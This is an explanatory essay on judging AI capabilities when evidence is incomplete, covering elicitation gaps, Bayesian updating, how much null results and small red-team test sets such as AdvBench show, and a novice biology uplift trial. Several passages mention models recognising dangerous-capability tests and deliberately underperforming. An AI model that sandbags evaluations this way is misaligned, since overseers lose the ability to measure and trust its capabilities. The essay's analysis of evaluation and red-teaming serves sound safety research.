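# Judging what AI can do when the evidence does not settle it: weighing claims, acting on small probabilities and keeping watch

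## What makes a question about AI capability hard to settle?

In AI research, a capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, which specify its tools, instructions, time and number of attempts. Researchers test for capabilities by giving a system tasks and scoring the results. This is called evaluation, and a fixed set of tasks is called a benchmark. Employers use the scores to decide what work to give a system, and developers and governments use them to decide what safeguards it needs. They often have to decide before the tests have given a clear answer.

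Many employers would like to know, for example, whether an AI system can do a week of a software engineer's work without help. This question cannot be answered with a plain yes or no because it does not specify the model, tools, level of reliability, tasks or date.

Even a model's name may not identify exactly which system is meant. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, two checkpoints (saved versions) of a model, both called Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's practice cyberattacks from start to finish. Tools matter as much. A model in a chat window can only suggest code, while the same model with access to a computer can run the code, read the error message and try again.

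The answer also depends on how reliable a model needs to be. The evaluator METR publishes a much-cited measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. An employer may want the much harder standard of nineteen successes in twenty. The newsletter Understanding AI also points out that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. But office work depends on other people and on other tasks, and sometimes nobody has made clear what needs doing.

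An answer about what AI can do can become misleading within months. McFadyen and colleagues report tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, seemed to stop making progress early on, however much computing the testers allowed. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed most of the steps on average.

Two people who disagree about whether AI can do a week of an engineer's work may both be right, if one is thinking of the best system anywhere succeeding once with a large budget and the other of how the product they use performs on an ordinary day. They would be disagreeing about the same thing if they asked whether a particular version of a model, with a terminal and web access, can finish at least eight in ten of their firm's week-long programming jobs to a standard the firm's reviewers accept.

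### What a system can do, usually does and tends to do

A single score can hide the difference between tasks that a model cannot do and tasks that it does only on some attempts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two using a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and a floor, the share that it solves on every attempt. Suppose a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, its success rate, floor and ceiling are all 60%. If it solves nine of the tasks two or three times each and the tenth never, its success rate can also be 60%, but its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. The second model is more capable, but too unreliable to leave unsupervised on a job that has to work the first time.

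Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on the use. An attacker who can try a hundred times and needs one success would look at the best, while a hospital would look at the worst. To avoid crediting a model with a fluke, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within its reach only if it solves the task in at least two separate runs.

Typical performance is how often a system succeeds when it tries. Whether and how it tries is a matter of propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The system produces poor allocations because of this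 bias, even though it can produce the best ones when gender and age are not factors.

The two also behave differently in the mathematics. The usual model of ability, from educational testing, gives the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the chance rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. More of a tendency does not always help. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. Their illustration is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the middle option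 is best. A reckless system goes for the 500 and an overcautious one takes the sure 10. Both fail, and neither failure has anything to do with arithmetic.

Romero and colleagues used prompts to steer six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of a tendency, and found that ability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. They made their own test items easy so that ability would not get in the way, which leaves open how much tendency matters in hard work. They stress that a given tendency may be decisive in one kind of work and irrelevant in another.

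The distinction matters for safety because a model with a harmless record may lack a dangerous ability or may merely tend not to use it. In the second case, a different prompt or some further training may be enough to bring the ability out. Tendencies can also distort tests of ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a model might recognise a test for a dangerous ability and deliberately do badly.

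### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Testers have to bring an ability out before they can score it. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance seen in a test and the performance that better elicitation could have produced.

Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the program that supplies a model's tools and organises its steps. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success establishes a lower limit on what a model can do, but a failure doesn't establish an upper limit, because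 testers have no principled way of telling when they have got the best out of a model.

That case is from 2024, but the choice of scaffold can still make a large difference with newer models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) predicted in advance that stronger models would need less help from their scaffolds, and its results went against that prediction. It tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 percentage points. Some of that difference may be due to tools, since the simplest scaffold had a web browser and the other two had web search. Still, the most capable Anthropic model in the study gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

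The gap is not equally wide everywhere, though. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than testers normally allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
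| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget for reading and writing was already large, which probably explains the small gain there. HealthBench is more informative because its budget started small and a vast increase still barely raised scores. The medical scores did rise by about 14 points when the models could submit more than one answer and keep the best.

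A model's measured capability also depends on what testers tell it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9 points when it was not. Someone who can easily check answers therefore has a more capable system than someone who cannot, even with the same model. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim only about the configuration tested.

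### Why a question stays open

Sometimes nobody has run a good test. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may measure a new model late or skip it. Other times a test exists but is too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its enlarged set of tasks included relatively few that the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks. Understanding AI noted that this left no firm upper bound on the model's ability and no way to tell whether an apparent acceleration in progress was real.

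In other cases there are plenty of results, but people can read them in several ways. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The AI models' answers had not changed. The results of Starace's study also depend on the analysis, because a software fault interrupted some of the runs. Leaving those runs out, instead of counting them as failures, raises the scaffold effect for Opus from 14 points to 28 on the harder tasks and lowers it from 13 points to 3 on the easier ones.

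Sometimes the evidence exists but is private. To judge whether a state's hackers could get dangerous help from a model, evaluators need to know how good those hackers are at elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart observe that this information is classified. AI companies also keep private much of what they know about how far AI speeds up their own research.

These obstacles need different remedies, so it helps to identify which one applies. If a test is missing, researchers can build it with enough money and time. If the dispute is over how to interpret an existing test, a new one will settle it only if the rival interpretations predict different results. If the evidence is private, someone outside needs access to it, and until then outsiders can infer little from public silence about what insiders have seen.

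### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

People can be more or less confident about a question that is still open. Probability can express this confidence as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how sure a person is of a claim, given what that person knows. A manager might give a 20% probability to the claim that the model can do eight in ten of the firm's week-long jobs. The claim is either true or false, so her 20% reflects the information she has. If she is good at estimating probabilities, about one in five of the claims to which she gives 20% will turn out to be true.

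Bayes' rule tells her how far to move when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the firm gives the model three old jobs and it finishes all of them. The manager estimates this would happen 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her initial belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. She multiplies those odds by 3 to get 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

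Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 firms in her position, the claim would be true for 20, and 12 of those would see three successes. It would be false for the other 80, but 16 of those would also see three successes. The claim is therefore true for 12 of the 28 firms that see this result, or 43%. The trial has about doubled her confidence, but she should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

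People can also use the rule to find where they disagree. A colleague may suspect that the old jobs were on the public internet, where the model could have learned the solutions in training. He may then think three successes almost as likely if the claim is false (say, 50%) as if it is true (60%). For him the ratio is 1.2, and the probability that the claim is true rises only from 20% to 23%. The two of them can now check whether the jobs were ever public. If the jobs never left the firm's own servers, he no longer has that reason to discount the result.

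A second trial on different jobs, with the same ratio of 3, would raise the manager's estimate from 43% to 69%. A second news report of the first trial should not change her estimate, and neither should a polished demonstration that the vendor could have staged whether or not the claim was true. A failure has a ratio below 1, and the more likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it, the lower the ratio.

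### The watching brief

People who have estimated a probability still have to decide what to do, and the watching brief, an arrangement from the law, is a useful model for that. A brief is a client's instructions to a barrister. GOV.WALES defines a watching brief as one that a barrister holds to follow a case for a client who is not directly involved. An insurer might want one if a judgment between two other companies could affect its own policies.

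British archaeologists have used the phrase "watching brief" for something more elaborate. *Standard and guidance for an archaeological watching brief* (2014), from the Chartered Institute for Archaeologists (CIfA), describes a formal programme of observation while other people dig for non-archaeological reasons on a site that may contain remains. All the parties agree a written plan before work begins. The archaeologist records what turns up and raises the alarm if a find needs more resources than are available. Under Buckinghamshire Council's *Generic brief for an archaeological watching brief or small-scale investigation*, the archaeologist then tells the council and the developer as soon as possible. If the remains cannot stay where they are, the find may lead to a full excavation, paid for from a contingency fund set out in the plan. The institute now calls this work "archaeological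 monitoring and recording", according to CIfA's *Standards Guidance changes overview* (2025).

A watching brief on an AI capability is a standing arrangement with three parts: a current probability for a precisely worded claim, a policy for the meantime, and a list of observations that would change either. The manager might estimate the probability at 43% and, for now, let the model take on week-long jobs, provided that an engineer reviews its work every evening and it cannot release anything to customers. The firm would reconsider after the next twenty jobs, or at once if the vendor replaced the model.

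For archaeologists, a watching brief is no substitute for excavating remains that people already know or infer to be there. Similarly, a firm with good evidence that a model can do something dangerous should do more than keep watch.

Someone who suspends judgement on whether the model can do the work may be right about the evidence, but has set no policy, so the existing arrangement continues by default. Picking a side does set a policy, but it treats 43% as if it were 0% or 100%. A manager who decides that the model cannot do the work stops giving it jobs, and so loses the evidence that could have corrected her. If she decides that it can, she drops the evening review and learns about failures from her customers.

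## When a test finds no sign of a capability, how much does that show?

A null result means that a test found no sign of the capability or effect it was meant to detect. If the model had failed all three of the old programming jobs that the firm's manager gave it, she should have lowered her 20% estimate. How far would depend on whether the test covered the system and conditions she cares about, and on how likely the model was to pass if it had the ability.

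### Which AI did the test cover?

A failed test is evidence about the system tested, but readers often take it as evidence about AI in general. Academic papers encourage this. For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". They found 112,303 records and used a language model to select 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or coding, and reported a numerical result. They estimate that the search caught about 60% of the relevant papers published since 2023.

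They measured how far the papers lagged using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

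The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers give no date for their tests. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text the two researchers could analyse, only 18.4% gave one. For the rest, they assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. Assuming a year instead reduced the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52. The typical paper did test a weaker model than the best available, but the true gap may be nearer a third of the headline figure. It may be larger than 3.52, since researchers who record their dates may take more care over their choice of model. The gap grew by about 4 points a year, and it grew over time under every delay they assumed.

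The way papers report their results makes the problem worse. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, which can change the results greatly, but only 21.2% of the full texts on such models state which setting the researchers used. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" cannot tell whether the failure came from a small, cheap model answering at once or from the best system of the day with a search engine.

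None of this shows that the negative findings are wrong, as *Frontier Lag* acknowledges. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail the same task. They did check whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, which would have suggested that old models explained much of the pessimism. They found no sign of this. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval running from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

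A reader therefore has no reason to assume that a negative paper is more out of date than a positive one. But if a 2023 model could do a task, its successors usually can too, whereas a 2023 model's failure is only weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can agree on which models failed and still disagree about what the failure shows. One well-known dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle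 with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so the minimum is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out the full list of moves without any tools. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

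Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. It objected that the long answers ran into limits on output. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Most models failed well before that, but some had written that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, have no solution because they involve six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team had scored the models as failing these anyway. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials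 for firm statistics.

The Apple team then revised the paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. They replied that with eight disks, models typically went wrong at around move 40 of 255, long before they could have reached their output limit. Most also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The team had ruled out tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, and programs that solve these puzzles were probably in the training data. That is a fair objection to Lawsen's last test, since a model could pass it by recalling a well-known program.

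Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument by experiment and found each side partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But when they gave it only river crossings that had a solution, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

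Small slips could explain part of the collapse. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake on every move, its chance of finishing without one is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves. That is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's error rate per move has not changed. But a constant error rate does not fit all of the results. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 of the twelve-disk one.

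Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported that MAKER, a system built from language models, had solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Even a 50% chance of doing that requires an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves. Single models still failed beyond five or six disks, so the builders had made a reliable system from models that were unreliable on their own.

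The Apple results were good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long lists of correct moves in one go without tools. They were much weaker evidence about what people could build with those models, or about whether AI can reason. The impossible river crossings provided no evidence, because a perfect reasoner would have failed them too.

### How far a null result should move a belief

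The impossible puzzles are an extreme case of a test with a low detection probability, which is the chance that a test reveals a capability that the model has. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let d be the detection probability. Suppose for now that there are no false positives, so a model without the capability never passes.

A null result can then come about in two ways. The model may have the capability and the test may miss it, which has probability p(1 − d). Or the model may lack the capability, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the model has the capability is the first of these divided by their sum:

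new probability = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In terms of odds, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 1 − d. For the manager's 20%, and for someone who starts at 50%, it works out as follows:

| Detection probability | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 0% (an impossible puzzle) | 20% | 50% |

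When a test finds nothing, the result nearly settles the question for the manager if the test would catch the ability nine times in ten, but hardly changes her mind if it would catch it one time in ten. Two people who agree that a test is excellent can still put the chance that the AI has the ability at 2.4% and 9% afterwards, because they started with different estimates. If the ability is dangerous, they may reasonably want different safeguards.

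Search teams use the same calculation to find wrecks. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two years of searching failed to find the wreckage. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts spread the probability over 75,000 possible positions on the sea floor. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1, which raised the probability of positions that nobody had searched.

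The team also had to decide how far to trust the searches. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. A working search seemed so unlikely to take that long that the team put a 70% probability on the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. The same adjustment makes sense for an AI test. Suppose a tester believes that a test would catch an ability 90% of the time if everything worked, but is only 30% sure that everything did. The overall chance of detection is then 30% of 90%, or 27%. A null result lowers the manager's probability that the AI has the ability from 20% to 15%, instead of to 2.4%.

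Testers still need a way to estimate d. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, a model that testers already know has the capability. If the test finds the capability in that model nine times out of ten, testers have some basis for setting d at 90%. AI companies routinely build such models, but Kaur reports that almost none publish how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much weight to give a null result. Even with it, they have to assume that the new model would show its abilities as readily as the control did.

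The assumption of no false positives also matters. It is reasonable for a task like writing a working program, which a model is unlikely to do by accident, but less so when graders must judge whether an answer is dangerous. If a share f of models without the capability also appear to have it, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f). With d at 90% and f at 10%, a null result lowers the manager's estimate from 20% to 2.7%, almost the same as before. But if the test is so easy to trigger that f is 85%, her estimate only falls to 14%. Kaur therefore warns against judging a test by how often it succeeds against unsafe models without also knowing how often it succeeds against safe ones.

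### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might learn what it is missing from examples and instructions it gets during use.

In the formula's terms, they are right that d never reaches 100%, so no null result can bring the probability down to zero, though a decision-maker may not need zero. Their more serious point is that nobody knows how close d comes to 100% for a given test. Testers have some grounds for a high figure if they have a positive control and have tried hard to elicit the ability, but none if they only typed a few questions into a chat window.

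How much a null result shows also depends on the purpose of the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the worry is that people will misuse a model, evaluators only have to find the abilities those people could find. They can be fairly confident of this if they are better at eliciting abilities than the likely attackers are. Evaluators have an advantage if they can use a version of the model without safety training, or train the model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because attackers can then do the same. A null result from a skilled team may therefore be reassuring about misuse by amateurs but much less so about misuse by a state.

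The allowance does not cover a system that might act against its developers' wishes, since it could use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the detection probability for these is zero however many other tests the model takes.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Besides whether a model has a capability, developers want to know how often it does something, such as giving a harmful answer when a user asks for one. They typically send it a few hundred harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Suppose they find none.

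If the true rate is r, and the answers to n requests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − r)^n. To find an upper limit on r, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 requests without a harmful answer, the upper limit on r is about 1%.

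The limit means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. The probability that the true rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the test.

Kaur applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A clean run on all 520 gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. How reassuring that is depends on the rate one is worried about:

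| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean run on 520 requests | Requests needed to bring that chance down to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a hundred would almost always give at least one on AdvBench, but a model that does so for one request in a thousand would more often than not give none. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, with 2,100 items, is still too small to meet the 5% standard at this lower rate.

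Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers, and we think it equally likely that the rate has halved or stayed the same. If the claimed drop is from 1% to 0.5%, a test of 520 requests that finds no harmful answers lowers the probability that the rate is still 1% from 50% to 7%. If the claimed drop is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability that the rate is still 0.1% only from 50% to 44%. The test therefore gives strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%, which would still produce a thousand harmful answers per million such requests.

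If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, a developer should expect about five from 520 requests, so seeing just one suggests that the true rate is lower. But one example that others can reproduce is enough to show that the model can produce such an answer, no matter how many other runs are clean.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to represent it. Nobody knows whether they are a good sample of real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

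### When tests share a blind spot

The arithmetic above assumes that every request is an independent trial, but people who write test sets often start from a few templates and reword them. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the tester learns less from ten versions than from ten unrelated requests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of requests in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 requests are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred requests, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has carried out only one trial.

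The same thing can happen with whole tests. Suppose the manager runs two tests, each with a 50% chance of detecting the ability if the model has it. If the tests are independent, two null results lower her estimate from 20% to 11% and then to 6%. But suppose both tests run the model in the same scaffold, which has a 50% chance of preventing the model from showing the ability. If the scaffold works, either test is certain to find the ability. Each test alone still has a 50% chance of detection, so the first null result still lowers her estimate to 11%. Further null results from tests in that scaffold would leave her estimate at 11%, because all the tests would fail for the same reason.

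This seems to be what went wrong in the search for Flight 447. The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent a signal under water. Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a passing ship had a 90% chance of detecting a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, a ship that passed close enough would have detected at least one 92% of the time. If they always survived or failed together, the figure was 72%. The team thought it more likely that both would survive or both would fail, and settled on 77%.

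The ships heard nothing from the beacons, so the area they had covered came to look much less promising, even though the wreck was in it. The team suspected that both beacons had failed in the crash, and drew up a second map that ignored the lack of a signal. In April 2011 a new sonar search found the wreck within a week, in one of that map's high-probability areas. Tests on a recovered beacon supported the team's suspicion.

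Anyone with a long list of null results for an AI system can take the same precaution by recalculating the probability without the evidence that depends on one doubtful assumption. Models may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested, which would weaken every test they can recognise. The best additional test is usually one that would fail for a different reason, perhaps one that another team runs with its own tools, or one that involves training the model on the task first.

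### A trial with 153 novices

Language models score well on written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. In a careful laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help such people in practice, and did not find that they do. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

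The participants worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of a core set of three tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

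Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it by about two and a half. They count strongly against a tripling, at least for novices like these using the models of mid-2025.

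Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were far too high, which showed that the tasks were much harder than people had expected. But the predictions also imply that AI would multiply the chance of success by 2.25. This lies inside the interval, so the trial did not show that they were wrong about how much AI would help.

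The low success rates also made the trial less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are detection probabilities, so they can go into the formula for a null result. Someone who gave a 20% probability to a doubling, and otherwise expected no effect, should come down only to about 14%. Someone who gave 20% to a tripling should come down to about 6%. (Both figures would be a little lower if the calculation also used the fact that the AI group did slightly worse.)

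Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of some benefit. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but this one uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who completed everything. Overall, the trial is better read as evidence of a modest benefit than of no benefit.

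The trial measured how much the models helped novices, which may be well short of how much they could help. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to look at. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users, better tools or newer models could make a difference. Unlike many of the papers in the *Frontier Lag* audit, theirs names the models, dates the tests and limits its main conclusion to the AI of mid-2025.

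A larger trial could narrow the interval. By a standard calculation, it would need around 300 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models would have changed again by the time the results came out.

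## When AI is reported to do something, what has been established?

If a vendor tells a manager that its model can do a week of an engineer's work, the vendor may mean that the model has finished such a job once, that it finishes nearly all such jobs, or that firms using it get more software written for their money. A single good example proves only the first claim. To prove that the model is reliable, the vendor needs to show a high success rate on jobs that weren't chosen to make the model look good. To prove that it is useful, someone has to compare work done with and without the model, counting the hours people spend giving instructions and correcting mistakes. People say "AI can do this" for all three claims, so they can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

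### One example that anyone can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand. Once someone offers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them in a minute and confirm the answer without having to trust that person.

Computers can now check difficult mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, filling in every step that mathematicians normally leave to the reader. A program called a proof checker then tests each step against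 a short list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

A proof that passes the check is correct no matter who or what wrote it, or how. A sceptic still has to confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's Last Theorem and that the proof does not assume anything it ought to prove. But the statement fits on one line, so people who cannot follow the proof can still check that it proves the right thing.

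Bayes' rule shows why trust in the claimant matters so little when a proof can be checked. Suppose a company announces every success it has, and also announces one in 20% of the cases where it has none, through error or exaggeration. Its announcement is then five times as likely if the success is real, a likelihood ratio of 5. A reader who trusts the company less should use a lower ratio. But a flawed proof would almost never pass a sound checker, so the ratio for a proof that passes is very large, and about the same whether or not the reader trusts the company.

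Readers cannot tell from the proof how long the work took, how many attempts failed first, or how much help the model had from mathematicians and existing formal proofs. They have to take Anthropic's word for the 30 hours, unless they set the model a similar task themselves.

Most work has no such checker. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video in one attempt, with no feedback, which he considers the work of a human expert. Readers can watch the video and disagree with him. Because his request let the model choose its own task, the video is good evidence about something the model does well but much weaker evidence about whatever a reader might need next. Mollick calls the model "jagged" because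 it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### From one success to a success rate

Demonstrations are a poor guide to reliability because the person giving them can choose which attempts to show. If a model succeeds at a task on only 5% of attempts, a vendor who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to film. If the model succeeds on 95% of attempts, the vendor is almost certain to get one. The film is therefore only 1.08 times as likely if the model is very reliable as if it nearly always fails, so it should barely change a manager's mind. If she picks the task herself and allows one attempt, a success is 19 times as likely from the reliable model as from the unreliable one (95% divided by 5%), even though a recording of it could look exactly like the vendor's film.

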